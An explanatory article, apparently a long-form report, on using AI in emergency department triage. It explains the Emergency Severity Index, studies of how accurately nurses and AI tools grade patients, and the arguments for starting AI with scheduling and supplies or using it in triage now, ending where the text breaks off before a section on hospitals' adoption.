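# AI in hospital triage: the case for and against, and who answers for its mistakes

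## How hospitals sort patients and where AI comes in

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. A nurse usually does it within minutes of a patient's arrival at the emergency department, because there are rarely enough free beds and doctors for everyone, and those who can safely wait have to. The CDC's *Emergency Department Visit Rates by Selected Characteristics* reports 155 million visits to US emergency departments in 2022. AI systems can now advise on triage, and in principle could do it alone. People disagree about whether hospitals should let them, or should first use AI for staff rosters and supply orders.

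The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) describes a 57-year-old who arrives with a cough that has lasted several days and who had a temperature of 38.3°C the night before. The handbook is the manual for the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale that 94% of US emergency departments use. Level 1 is the most urgent and level 5 the least. The triage nurse assigns the patient's level, called the acuity level, by working through four questions in a fixed order.

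### The four questions

The first question is whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention right now. A patient who is unresponsive, has a blocked airway or is in anaphylactic shock gets level 1, with no further triage questions. Only treatments count as interventions at this step, so a stroke patient who needs an urgent brain scan but is otherwise stable does not qualify.

Second, is this a high-risk situation, or is the patient newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the patient is level 2. The handbook's examples include chest pain that could be a heart attack, signs of a stroke, fever in someone on chemotherapy, and a patient who is actively suicidal. This step relies heavily on the nurse's judgement. A pain score of 7 or more out of 10 makes a patient a candidate for level 2 but doesn't guarantee it. Someone with an injured limb and a pain score of 10 can wait with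 ice and painkillers, while someone in a sickle cell crisis should not wait. The handbook cites research that found nurses were about 43% accurate at this step. The patient with the cough looks likely to have pneumonia or a virus, so the answer at first is no.

The third question is how many resources the patient will use before a doctor can decide where they go next. Blood and urine tests together count as one resource, however many the doctor orders. An X-ray counts as another. Pills, prescriptions and splints don't count. Patients expected to need two or more resources are level 3, those who need one are level 4, and those who need none are level 5. The lower part of the scale is therefore largely a forecast of how much work a patient will require. The patient with the cough would be level 3 if they needed a chest X-ray and blood tests.

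The nurse checks vital signs last, and reconsiders the level if an adult has a heart rate above 100, takes more than 20 breaths a minute or has an oxygen saturation below 92%. This patient has a heart rate of exactly 100, but takes 26 breaths a minute and has an oxygen saturation of 90%, so in the handbook they move up to level 2. Crossing a limit does not automatically move a patient up, though. In another of the handbook's cases, a 34-year-old with abdominal pain has a heart rate of 102 but otherwise normal readings, and stays at level 3. In a third, a 72-year-old with chronic lung disease has an oxygen saturation of 91%, which is normal for her. She still moves up to level 2, because she has an infected cat bite and takes steroids that could be hiding a serious infection.

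### What a level changes

A patient's triage level determines their place in the queue and often where in the building they go. The Australian, Canadian and Manchester scales also set how long a patient at each level may wait for a doctor, but the ESI does not. Countries that adopt the ESI sometimes add their own limits. *Undertriage of geriatric trauma patients in the emergency department* describes a Polish adaptation with maximum waits of zero, 10, 60, 120 and 240 minutes for the five levels.

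In the United States, the most urgent patients see someone within minutes, and many emergency departments send the least urgent to a separate "fast track". *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times* describes one hospital where physicians see patients in levels 1 to 3 in the main area, while levels 4 and 5 go to a fast track staffed mainly by advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage*, nurses put 50 to 70% of patients in level 3, the middle level, and those patients face long waits.

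In *Does Practice Match Protocol?*, Tsige, Nasir and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of patients whom nurses at a large New York hospital had triaged within ten minutes of each other. In the 92 pairs with one level 2 and one level 3 patient, the median wait for a clinician was 35.5 minutes at level 2 and 60.5 minutes at level 3. Yet in about a third of those pairs, the level 3 patient saw a clinician first. Level 3 patients also waited longer in the fast track, where the median was 76 minutes, than in the acute area, where it was 46.

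That finding comes from one hospital and a small convenience sample. For children, Foster, Ormseth and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Triage Score and Resource Use for Children*, used a national survey and found much smaller gaps. Children without behavioural health complaints waited a median of 13 minutes at levels 1 and 2, and 17 minutes at levels 4 and 5. Among children with behavioural health complaints, the level had no detectable association with the wait after adjustment for other features of the visit. A more accurate grade, whether from a nurse or a machine, helps only as far as the department acts on it. The Emergency Nurses Association also warns that colleagues sometimes push triage nurses to downgrade patients because the department is full.

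### Two ways to be wrong

Under-triage means grading a patient as less urgent than they are, which can delay treatment such as antibiotics for sepsis. Over-triage means grading a patient as more urgent than they are, which takes up a bed and a clinician's attention that someone sicker may need.

Suppose ten patients come in with similar chest pain, one of them is having a heart attack, and the nurse cannot tell which. If the nurse assigns all ten to level 2, nobody is under-triaged but up to nine are over-triaged. If the nurse assigns all ten to level 3, the nine are fine but the patient having the heart attack is left in the waiting room. Being more or less cautious only exchanges one error for the other. Reducing both requires telling the patients apart more accurately.

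Triage software involves the same trade-off between under-triage and over-triage. *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit*, a 2026 test of a Swedish injury model on Norwegian trauma records, tried one model at two settings. The cautious setting under-triaged 5.0% of severely injured patients and over-triaged 61.0% of the rest. At the other setting, the figures were 16.8% and 35.0%. In actual practice, according to the registry, they were 56.0% and 30.6%. Changing the setting reduced one error and increased the other, but both settings missed far fewer severely injured patients than existing practice, and the second did so with a fairly small increase in over-triage. The test covered ambulance triage of injuries, which is a narrower task than sorting everyone who walks into an emergency department.

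### How often nurses get it wrong

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) is the largest measurement of triage accuracy. It covers 5,315,176 adult visits to the 21 emergency departments of Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a large health system, between 2016 and 2020. Because there were too many visits to review individually, a group of emergency physicians and nurses wrote rules for judging each triage grade by which drugs and procedures the patient then received, how many resources they used and where they went next. For example, a patient graded 3 who then needed a ventilator counts as under-triaged, and one graded 2 who used fewer than two resources counts as over-triaged. When clinicians reviewed 200 records without seeing the results of the rules, they agreed with those results 96% of the time.

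By these rules, nurses misgraded 32.2% of visits, under-triaging 3.3% and over-triaging 28.9%. The under-triage rate is low mainly because few patients are critically ill. Nurses gave a level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of the patients who needed a critical intervention. The other third, including people in septic shock, got middle or lower grades. The under-triage rate also varied threefold between hospitals.

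The over-triage figure deserves some suspicion. Under the handbook, nurses should give level 2 to a suicidal patient or a survivor of sexual assault, whatever tests they need, but Sax and colleagues count that grade as over-triage if the patient used fewer than two resources. They concede that their data capture pain and distress poorly. Their stricter count of over-triage, which includes only patients graded 2 or 3 who used no resources, is about 7% of visits, and their stricter count of under-triage is about 1%.

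Newer estimates put nurses' accuracy higher. *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) pooled 27 studies with 510,777 patients and found that the scale identifies about 82% of adults who soon die or go to intensive care, missing nearly a fifth. *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026), which has the most recent figure, analysed 418,025 visits to one Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. Of the patients who died in the hospital or reached intensive care within 24 hours, 12.4% had a grade of 3, 4 or 5.

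A third, a fifth and an eighth are hard to compare directly because each study defined "critically ill" differently. Part of the gap may also reflect the trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms. Nurses in Boston gave 39% of patients a level 1 or 2, against 18% in the Californian hospitals, and nurses who assign those levels twice as often will miss fewer emergencies. This is only a partial explanation, since the Boston patients may have been sicker.

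Both datasets also predate the fifth edition of the ESI, which appeared in 2023. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (2026) applies the fifth edition's criteria, but only to children with mental or behavioural health complaints. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Two-thirds of pediatric mental health triage scores inaccurate* reports that two-thirds of the grades across the study's 74,564 visits were wrong, and that nurses over-triaged 57% of the visits.

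### Two kinds of AI

Developers have tried to improve on these numbers with two different kinds of system. The older kind is the risk model, which learns statistically from past hospital records to estimate a patient's chance of some outcome. It uses information available at the triage desk, typically age, vital signs, the main complaint and how the patient arrived, and sometimes medical history from the electronic record. *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage* (Souza, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 publications, most of them on models of this kind. One of the best known is e-triage, a 2018 system that was a forerunner of the commercial tool TriageGO. It estimates the risk of death, intensive care or an emergency procedure, and its developers evaluated it on 172,726 adult visits.

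Someone has to choose the cut-offs that turn a predicted probability into a triage level. For example, a risk of intensive care above 15% might mean level 2, and a risk between 3% and 15% might mean level 3 (these numbers are invented). The choice depends on how much over-triage a hospital will accept to avoid missing an emergency, which the statistics can't determine.

Developers also have to choose which outcome the model predicts. A patient in anaphylactic shock needs adrenaline at once but may go home the same day. The handbook grades that patient level 1 and states that a likely discharge makes no difference. A model that predicts only intensive care admission would tend to rank the same patient low, which is a good reason to include emergency procedures among the outcomes. Some developers avoid this problem by training a model to predict the grade a nurse would give, but such a model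 also learns the nurses' mistakes.

The second kind is the language model, an AI system trained on text to read and write free text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It needs no training on the hospital's own records. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) includes the full instructions for one such model, gpt-4o-mini, which is old and small. The model is told to act as a triage nurse with over 20 years of experience, given a summary of the five ESI levels, and asked for a number from 1 to 5 with a short justification. It then receives the patient's complaint, vital signs and pain score in a sentence or two.

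This approach is flexible, and a nurse can read the reasoning. But the model gives a grade without a probability, so a hospital has no cut-off to adjust, and the grade depends heavily on how the instructions are worded. Zhang's instructions list stroke under level 1, but the handbook puts a stable patient with signs of stroke at level 2, so a model that followed the instructions would depart from the handbook.

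### AUC and calibration

Studies of risk models report two measures of quality that are easy to confuse. The first is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who does not. Suppose a model gives four patients risks of 30%, 10%, 8% and 2%, and the first and third end up in intensive care. Pairing each patient who went to intensive care with each who did not gives four pairs. The model ranks three correctly, but puts the patient at 10% above the patient at 8%. Its AUC is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

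Researchers can score nurses in the same way, since ESI levels are also a ranking. Nguyen found that nurses scored 0.82 for patients aged 18 to 64 and 0.75 for those aged 80 and over. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) describes a study in which a model scored 0.92 at predicting severe illness, compared with 0.86 for human assessment.

The second measure, calibration, is how closely the probabilities a model gives match how often the predicted outcome happens. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 10% risk of intensive care, about ten of them should end up there. If 20 do, the invented 15% cut-off would keep all 100 at level 3, although their true risk of 20% belongs in level 2. The AUC does not detect this error, because halving every probability leaves the patients in the same order.

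The same ESI level can mean a higher risk for an older patient than for a younger one. Nguyen found that patients aged 80 and over had about twice the risk of death or early intensive care of adults under 65 at the same level, and three and a half times the risk at level 3. Kim and colleagues note that risk models tend to overestimate as the predicted risk rises, which they regard as the safer error. It is safer for the patient in question, but it leads to more over-triage.

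### Who has the last word

A hospital that buys one of these systems must decide how much control to give it. Suppose the nurse would assign the patient with the cough level 3 and the software assigns level 2. If the tool only advises, the nurse sees its suggestion and enters whichever level seems right. The tool has more influence if it sets a default, because level 2 is already filled in and stands unless the nurse changes it. Both arrangements count as decision support, since a clinician still decides. In autonomous triage, level 2 takes effect without a clinician approving it first.

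The first two are harder to tell apart at a busy triage desk than on paper. A nurse with a full waiting room may accept a default without much thought, and even plain advice can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. Harden reported in *AI in Emergency Medicine* in August 2026 that emergency departments generally use AI to support clinicians, not to make medical decisions autonomously.

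Vendors also use the word "triage" for software that reorders the scans waiting for a radiologist, so that a suspected brain haemorrhage moves to the top of the list. This software does not grade arriving patients, and Kim and colleagues left it out of their review.

There are two main positions on how far hospitals should go with AI in triage. One is that they should start with scheduling, staffing and supplies, because a wrong triage grade can lead to a patient's death and, as Souza and colleagues conclude, many triage tools are not yet reliable enough for safe use on a large scale. The other is that hospitals should bring AI into triage now, because nurses already misgrade up to a third of patients without it, and those errors will continue while hospitals wait.

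## The case for starting with scheduling and supplies

If software orders too few gloves, someone sees the empty shelf and borrows a box from another ward. But if it grades a patient with sepsis as level 4, the patient sits in the waiting room, and the staff may not notice the mistake until it is too late. A reader commenting on thenearsight, a Substack newsletter, concluded that hospitals should "start with less critical decision-making, like supplies and routine scheduling". The comment carries no authority. The professional bodies with some authority have supplied most of the premises for this conclusion, but they generally don't draw it.

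### What the professional bodies want

*Triage Qualifications and Competency* (Proehl, 2025) sets out the Emergency Nurses Association's official position that validated AI programs may support triage but cannot replace a competent clinician's judgement and presence. The association regards the evidence on accuracy as mixed. Proehl cites one study in which a program graded patients significantly more accurately than nurses did, and another that noted that AI tended to over-triage.

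Emergency physicians take a similar position. The *Statement of Principles* (2026), from the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) and other organisations in the specialty, keeps authority over patient care decisions with physicians. It also calls for independent validation of AI tools under the conditions of emergency medicine, including time-critical work. Both positions exclude autonomous triage but leave room for decision support.

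National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, went further in 2024 and called for "an immediate pause" on AI in health care settings. Its executive director, Bonnie Castillo, told a US Senate forum on AI that safe nursing depends on continuous in-person assessment by a registered nurse. The union surveyed more than 2,300 of its members between January and March 2024. Half said their employer used software to work out patients' acuity from electronic records and predict how many hours of nursing those patients would need. Of those, 69% said the software's measurement did not match their own assessment. Among nurses whose hospitals used scores to predict a patient's outcome, complications or discharge, 40% said they could not change a score they disagreed with.

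The union surveyed only its own members, and a mismatch between a nurse's assessment and the software's doesn't show which was right. The acuity software is also used largely to set staffing, so the 69% figure partly reflects complaints about an administrative tool. Anyone who wants to start with scheduling therefore can't easily cite the union for support.

Nurses generally seem to see more danger in clinical uses of AI. McKinsey's *Nurses share promise and pitfalls of AI* reports an American Nurses Foundation survey from March 2024, in which 38% of nurses rated AI "very risky" for improving diagnosis and clinical decisions, compared with 18% for improving productivity.

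### Expected harm

The argument is easier to examine as a formula:

expected harm = decisions × error rate × share not caught in time × harm per uncaught error

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose software grades 100,000 patients and makes a dangerous error in 2% of cases. Clinicians catch 70% of those 2,000 errors in time, which leaves 600 patients exposed to harm. Suppose other software fills in 100,000 lines of supply orders and gets 5% of them wrong. Staff catch 98% of those 5,000 errors, and the other 100 cause shortages, most of them harmless.

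The last term widens the gap. If one in 20 of the exposed patients comes to serious harm, that is 30 people. If one in 100 of the shortages seriously harms someone, that is one person. Triage seriously harms 30 times as many people even though its software makes fewer errors, because staff miss 15 times the share of errors and each missed error is five times as likely to cause serious harm. Better software alone would therefore struggle to close the gap. If the error rate stayed at 2%, clinicians would have to catch 99% of the dangerous errors for triage to cause as little serious harm as supplies.

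### Irreversible errors and little time

Harm per error is high in triage because some of the harm is permanent. Proehl warns that a patient given the wrong grade may deteriorate or die. A hospital can usually repair a supply error by borrowing, substituting or reordering, and it can adjust the software after each one. In triage, the first patients the software misgrades may be harmed before the hospital can correct it.

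Triage nurses also have little time for checking. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools*, by Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues, lists urgency and the pressure of the emergency department among the reasons risk prediction there is unusually hard. A purchasing clerk can set aside an odd-looking order until the afternoon, but a triage nurse has another patient waiting. *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma*, from the nonprofit patient-safety organisation ECRI, adds that AI systems can produce wrong answers that look authoritative, and that clinicians who come to depend on them may lose some of their critical thinking. ECRI was writing about diagnosis, but a triage nurse makes a related judgement with less information.

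A triage grade isn't final, however. Nurses are supposed to reassess people in the waiting room, so they may catch an error an hour later that they missed at the desk. But in a crowded department, an hour may be too long, and reassessment is one of the first tasks nurses fall behind on.

### Errors that are hard to see afterwards

Hospital records show the care a patient received, which may differ from the care the patient needed. Suppose software grades a woman with an early infection as level 4. She waits three hours, gets worse and goes to intensive care. Her record shows that she became very ill, but a reviewer may never ask whether faster treatment would have kept her out of intensive care. If she gives up waiting and goes home, the record contains even less information.

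Over-triage can also be hard to detect. A patient graded level 2 may get more tests because of the grade, and the tests then make the grade look justified. The large Californian study by Sax and colleagues judged grades partly by the resources patients went on to use, so it could have missed some over-triage.

Hospitals also miss or fail to report many harms that have nothing to do with AI. ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access*, its list of patient safety concerns for 2026, ranks AI in diagnosis first, but it also ranks the failure to recognise and report harm fifth and a culture of blame eighth. In its coverage of the list, TechTarget (2026) wrote that health systems can't improve what they don't accurately measure. ECRI's *Artificial Intelligence Healthcare Resource Hub* reports that 7% of attendees at one webinar knew of an incident at their own facility where AI could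 have contributed to actual or potential harm. We can't tell from a webinar poll whether such incidents are rare or staff rarely recognise them.

This argument is strong for a single case but weaker across many cases. Hospitals record deaths and intensive care admissions, and researchers have used those records to find emergencies that nurses missed. A hospital could check its triage software in the same way, but it would need data from thousands of visits and some skilled analysis, whereas it can check a supply tool by counting what is in the stockroom.

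### One model, the same mistake everywhere

Two nurses who each misgrade 2% of patients will often misgrade different ones, but two hospitals that run the same model are more likely to misgrade the same kind of patient. Beta blockers, for instance, hold down the heart rate, so a model that relies heavily on heart rate might underrate a serious infection in patients who take them. Every hospital with that model would tend to make the same mistake on every shift, and a second opinion from the same software would not catch it.

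The expected number of errors could be the same as with nurses. But the harm would fall on one group, and it might take longer to discover, because 50 hospitals with two cases each would attribute them to bad luck. This argument relies on the fact that identical software gives identical answers to identical inputs, which needs no trial to establish. How much the effect matters in practice is much less certain.

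Patients and records also differ between hospitals. In *Can Application of Artificial Intelligence Improve ED Triage Performance?*, a 2023 statement for the American Academy of Emergency Medicine, Waligora, Sherwin and Soucy were favourable to AI triage but warned that models may do better on patients who resemble those in their training data. A model that is reliable at one hospital could therefore perform poorly at another, so a good record elsewhere is weak evidence of safety.

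One advantage of a shared fault is that the vendor can correct it everywhere at once, whereas retraining thousands of nurses takes far longer. Until the correction arrives, though, someone has to be able to switch the software off. *The Skeptics’ Guide to AI* (Milne, 2026), a set of slides on emergency medicine, includes the question "Who can pause the system?"

Supply software can also have faults that affect many hospitals at once. If the same model leads every hospital in a region to order too little saline, the hospitals can't borrow from each other. These errors are as correlated as errors in triage, so the case for starting with supplies then depends on how much harm the shortage does.

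### Consent

Patients who object to AI in a planned appointment can say so or go elsewhere. The American Hospital Association's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026) lists 14 recommendations by ECRI, including one that hospitals should disclose their use of AI in diagnosis, obtain informed consent and let patients opt out. That is hard to do at a triage desk, where someone having a stroke may be unable to speak and explaining the software to a frightened family takes minutes the patient needs.

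This is one of the weaker arguments. Patients don't choose their triage nurse either, and hospitals don't ask them to approve the software that sets the night rota. If the tool only advises, a hospital could also let patients who are able to object opt out, and have the nurse assess their urgency without it.

### Basu on sorting by need

Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, worries more about what software responds to than about how many errors it makes. His model of good triage is Dominique-Jean Larrey, a French army surgeon of the 1790s who treated the most dangerously wounded first, whatever their rank. Basu accepts that any system with limited capacity must sort people, but he considers sorting legitimate only so far as it follows need. He fears that software will instead respond to a patient's social identity, or to how well she describes her illness in words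 the system recognises. His example is a woman who says only that she feels "just off". Ordering supplies avoids this risk because a stock count doesn't depend on how anyone describes a symptom.

But Basu doesn't conclude that hospitals should start with administration. He writes that software is not inherently the problem, and some of his best evidence is about nurses using the ESI. He points out that nurses in the Californian study under-triaged 176,131 patients. They did so 37% more often with patients who had recently been in intensive care, although those patients' charts recorded how ill they had been.

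Software could retrieve that information. In an interview, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise describes a triage tool that reads the nurse's notes and searches the record for history the patient forgot to mention. Goettl is enthusiastic about this use, though he worries that companies build clinical tools without nurses and wants a triage nurse involved in any redesign of the emergency department. Basu's essay is a good reason to examine what a triage tool has learned, but it doesn't justify keeping all such tools out.

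### Learning where mistakes are cheap

AHA lists ECRI's advice to assign clear responsibility for each AI tool, document its use, train staff to report its errors and track differences between groups of patients. A hospital new to AI will probably do some of this badly at first, and it is better to make those mistakes when managing supplies than in triage.

Emergency medicine already treats people this way, and it would be odd to ask less of software than of a new nurse. The Emergency Nurses Association wants nurses to have at least a year of emergency experience before they do triage, with continuing observation and record checks afterward. ACEP and its co-signatories want trainees to demonstrate clinical reasoning before they start using AI in their practice under supervision.

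Administrative work may also account for more of the delay. Milne attributes crowding in emergency departments to a lack of inpatient beds. When admitted patients have no bed, they stay in the emergency department and new arrivals wait behind them. Better bed planning might reduce the number of people waiting, while more accurate triage grades would change who waits.

It is less clear that the lessons carry over to triage. Forecasting supplies teaches a hospital about vendors, outages and bad data, but very little about whether a tired nurse will overrule a wrong grade. Waligora and colleagues recommend learning more directly, by running the triage software alongside the existing process for several months and comparing the results. If staff don't see the software's grades during that time, its mistakes can't affect anyone's care. Many hospitals also have experience with AI already. According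 to the AHA, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI linked to their electronic records in 2024.

### What would sink the argument

Part of the argument rests on values, such as how many cancelled appointments are as bad as one death. The rest depends on facts, and it would fail if any of these premises turned out to be badly wrong:

- Clinicians miss a much larger share of a triage tool's dangerous errors than other staff miss of an administrative tool's errors. In the invented example, this made more difference than anything else.
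- Administrative errors rarely hurt patients. This is plausible for gloves and doubtful for staffing. 404 Media quotes National Nurses United listing staffing levels among "life-and-death decisions", next to patient acuity and treatment. ECRI, in a report that MedTech Dive covered, also urged careful consideration before hospitals bring AI into their operations, as well as into clinical practice.
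- Experience with administrative tools makes a hospital better at supervising clinical ones, and does so better than a silent trial of the triage tool itself.
- Waiting costs little, because nurses with the tool would do no better than nurses without it.

The last premise matters most because the formula includes the harm that occurs with a tool but not the harm that occurs without one. If nurses alone would have left 700 patients exposed in the example, software that leaves 600 exposed has protected 100 people, even if it looks bad compared with the supply orders.

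*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) gives some idea of the harm that delaying AI triage could cause. It pools four studies of adults in emergency departments and reports an AUC of 0.874 for predicting critical illness or deterioration. In the four studies that allowed a direct comparison, the AI-assisted models scored 0.065 to 0.120 higher than the alternative. From figures like these, it projects 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness per 10,000 visits, but 45 to 120 more false alarms.

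These are projections based on assumed thresholds and rates of illness, and Ashour and El-Banna stress that a higher AUC does not establish better outcomes for patients. They want trials at several hospitals before routine use. This supports caution about triage, but it does not show that supplies must come first. If the projections are right, a hospital that keeps such a tool out of triage misses 120 to 380 more critically ill patients per 100,000 visits.

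## The case for using AI in triage now

Supporters of AI triage judge a tool by how much it changes the harm that nurses' errors already cause, not by how much harm remains. Moderate supporters want AI only for decision support, while others want autonomous triage wherever tests show that AI does better.

### Measured against nurses alone

In the invented example, triage software with a 2% error rate left 600 of 100,000 patients exposed to harm. Suppose nurses alone make dangerous errors in 3% of cases, and clinicians again catch 70% of them. Without the tool, 900 patients are exposed, 300 more than with it. If one in 20 exposed patients comes to serious harm, using the tool prevents serious harm to 15 people.

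The supply software looked far safer than the triage software because it seriously harmed only one person. But if clerks without software would have caused twice as many shortages, it also spared only one person. On these numbers, preventing errors does more good in triage, because errors there are more dangerous.

The result depends on clinicians catching the same share of errors as before. If they relax because the software is usually right, and catch only 55% of its errors, 900 patients are exposed, the same number as without the tool.

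In practice, AI tools may also beat nurses by less than this. The four studies of adults that Ashour and El-Banna pooled varied so much that a model's AUC in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.92. Nurses in Nguyen's Boston study scored 0.82 for adults under 65. The comparison is rough because the patients and outcomes differ, but a hospital where the model performed at the bottom of that range might gain nothing.

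### What waiting does to patients

The argument is urgent because there is evidence that delay kills. In *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department*, Jones, Moulton and colleagues (2022) studied 5.2 million patients admitted by major English emergency departments between April 2016 and March 2018. They used age, other illnesses, crowding and several other factors to predict how many patients would die within 30 days, then compared this with the actual number. Mortality rose steadily as the time from arrival to admission increased from five hours to 12, the limit of the accurate data. The researchers estimate one extra death for every 82 patients whose move to a ward is delayed beyond six to eight hours.

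ONS's *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025) covers 6.7 million people, including those who went home. It leaves out the most urgent patients, who often die soon after arrival. Compared with patients who spent two hours in the department, those who spent six had 1.6 times the odds of dying within 30 days of leaving, and those who spent 12 had 2.1 times the odds.

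More recent data support this. Howlett, Cameron and Wood (2026), in *Medical patient boarding in the emergency department as a source of crowding*, followed 49,034 medical admissions at three English departments between July 2023 and May 2025. Each additional four hours of waiting for a ward bed was associated with 8.4% higher odds of death within 30 days. It was also associated with 8.6 more hours in hospital after the wait, which keeps the next patient waiting for a bed. *Corridor care and boarding harm* (2026), on the emergency medicine blog St Emlyn's, describes a study by Rizer and colleagues of 173,000 admissions at five US hospitals, in which each excess hour of waiting for a bed raised the relative risk of early deterioration by 0.8%.

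None of these studies is an experiment. Patients who stay longer may have more complicated illnesses that the records don't fully capture, and the ONS warns that its analysis cannot show that waiting causes the deaths.

The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *How many deaths will it take before we see a meaningful plan* (2026) uses the association between long waits and deaths to estimate that England had 15,860 excess deaths in 2025. That year, 1,141,944 patients spent 12 hours or more in major emergency departments while waiting for admission, and the college assumes one extra death for every 72 of them. The college calls its estimate conservative because the ratio comes from Jones and colleagues' figures for shorter waits, of eight to 12 hours. The estimate would still be too high if waiting caused only part of the association.

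A bigger problem with using these deaths as an argument for AI triage is that most of this evidence concerns people who have already seen a doctor and need a ward bed, which triage software can't provide. The college's president, Ian Higginson, says the solutions "lie outside the walls of our departments". In an article for the college, Howlett and colleagues propose that a hospital with 20 patients stuck in its emergency department admit one extra patient a day for three weeks, and then never let the backlog return. If AI can help with that, the evidence on waiting supports using it first in administration.

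Better triage can save lives even if the queue gets no shorter, because waiting harms some patients far more than others. If another hour adds a 1% risk of death for one patient and a 0.01% risk for the patient ahead of them, swapping the two removes nearly all of the added risk without changing the total wait. Research Money's *Hundreds of Canadians are dying “needless, avoidable deaths”* quotes three emergency physicians on patients who deteriorate in the waiting room and die before anyone assesses them. Those are the deaths that a better triage grade could most plausibly prevent. The article's estimate of 8,000 to 15,000 Canadian deaths a year, however, covers crowding in general and is extrapolated from UK data.

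### How much delay a wrong grade causes

The Californian group that measured nurses' accuracy has published two studies on this. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) examined 5,929 patients with a brain bleed, a tear in the aorta or a major heart attack, and found that nurses had under-triaged 36.7% of them.

When patients with a brain bleed were under-triaged, doctors ordered blood pressure drugs 33.3 minutes later than for correctly graded patients, but ordered the brain scan only 2.4 minutes later. For patients with a torn aorta, the delays were 17.6 minutes for the drugs and 8.9 minutes for the scan. Those patients also spent 64 minutes longer in the department before moving on for definitive treatment. Sax and colleagues cite estimates that a tear near the heart kills between 0.5% and 2% of patients per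 hour. If under-triage caused the whole 64-minute delay, roughly one more patient would die for every 50 to 200 under-triaged patients with such a tear.

For heart attacks, under-triage made almost no difference. Every department in the study had a protocol for triage nurses to get a rapid ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and the order typically came within five minutes of arrival, whatever the patient's triage grade. This simple protocol seems to have protected these patients from triage errors without AI.

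The average delay is also small. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*, analysed 5.3 million visits and found that under-triaged high-acuity patients waited an average of eight minutes longer for care than correctly graded ones. That average could include a few disastrously long waits, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that misgrading alone causes deaths on the scale of the English figures.

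Over-triaged low-acuity patients also stayed 42 minutes longer than correctly graded ones. Ashour and El-Banna projected that AI triage would produce up to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. If each one added 42 minutes, the total would be 84 hours, or about half a minute per visit. If the projection holds, catching the extra emergencies would be well worth the added time.

### Information the nurse doesn't have

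A tool that searches the medical record, like the one Goettl describes, could help with the patients nurses under-triage. In the 2026 study, these patients had more existing illness, took more high-risk medicines and had used more health care recently than patients correctly given a middle or high grade.

INFORMS's *Digital First Responder* (2026) gives the example of a 69-year-old man with a small cut on his head after a ceiling collapse. He is walking around and checking on other people, so he looks like a low priority. But he takes warfarin, a drug that prevents clotting, and may be bleeding inside his skull. Software that detected the prescription would alert the nurse that he needs an immediate scan.

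The article's prototype is less impressive than the example. On 100 handbook cases, a small language model chose the exact ESI level 56% of the time, against 59% for humans in earlier research. It under-triaged only two of the 100, partly because it tended to choose more urgent levels. The article recommends that clinicians keep the decision.

AI doesn't always do better than nurses with complicated patients. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses with two language models on children in a real emergency department. ChatGPT 4o, now an old model, detected severe cases better than the nurses did but over-triaged more. Nurses did better with children who had chronic conditions, whose long medical histories should give software its biggest advantage.

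Hospitals can already buy a moderate version of AI triage. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes a risk model trained on each hospital's own data. The model recommends level 1 or 2 when the risk of death, intensive care or emergency surgery is high enough, and uses the chance of admission to separate levels 3 to 5. The recommendation appears within seconds, with the reasons in ordinary language. Cheng (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, summarises a study in which nurses identified critically ill patients more accurately with a broadly similar tool.

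### Who is acting on this view

The largest plan is in England and covers triage before patients reach a hospital. In *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* (July 2026), NHS England promises an AI triage tool in the NHS App for more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and for all users by April 2028. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers. It then either directs the patient to a service, such as a GP, a pharmacy, an emergency department or advice on self-care, or gives clinicians information to help them set priorities.

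It is not entirely clear how much the tool will decide without a clinician. According to an NHS blog post, AI-assisted triage in the app "will include clinical review". But if the tool directs someone to self-care and no clinician looks at the case until later, the tool has in practice made that decision alone.

The evidence behind the plan is thin. The tool's first trial took place at one rural GP practice with 23,000 patients, where NHS England reports 29% fewer people queuing on the phone. The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* notes that nobody has independently published that figure. Shorter phone queues also don't show that the tool sent people to the right place.

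*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% in studies of similar tools, and no reports of serious harm attributable to the tools. But the study with the 2% rate covered only 581 assessments. A harm that affected one patient in 1,000 would more likely than not be absent from a study that size, yet it would affect about 200 of the first 200,000 people to use the app.

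Hospitals have moved as well:

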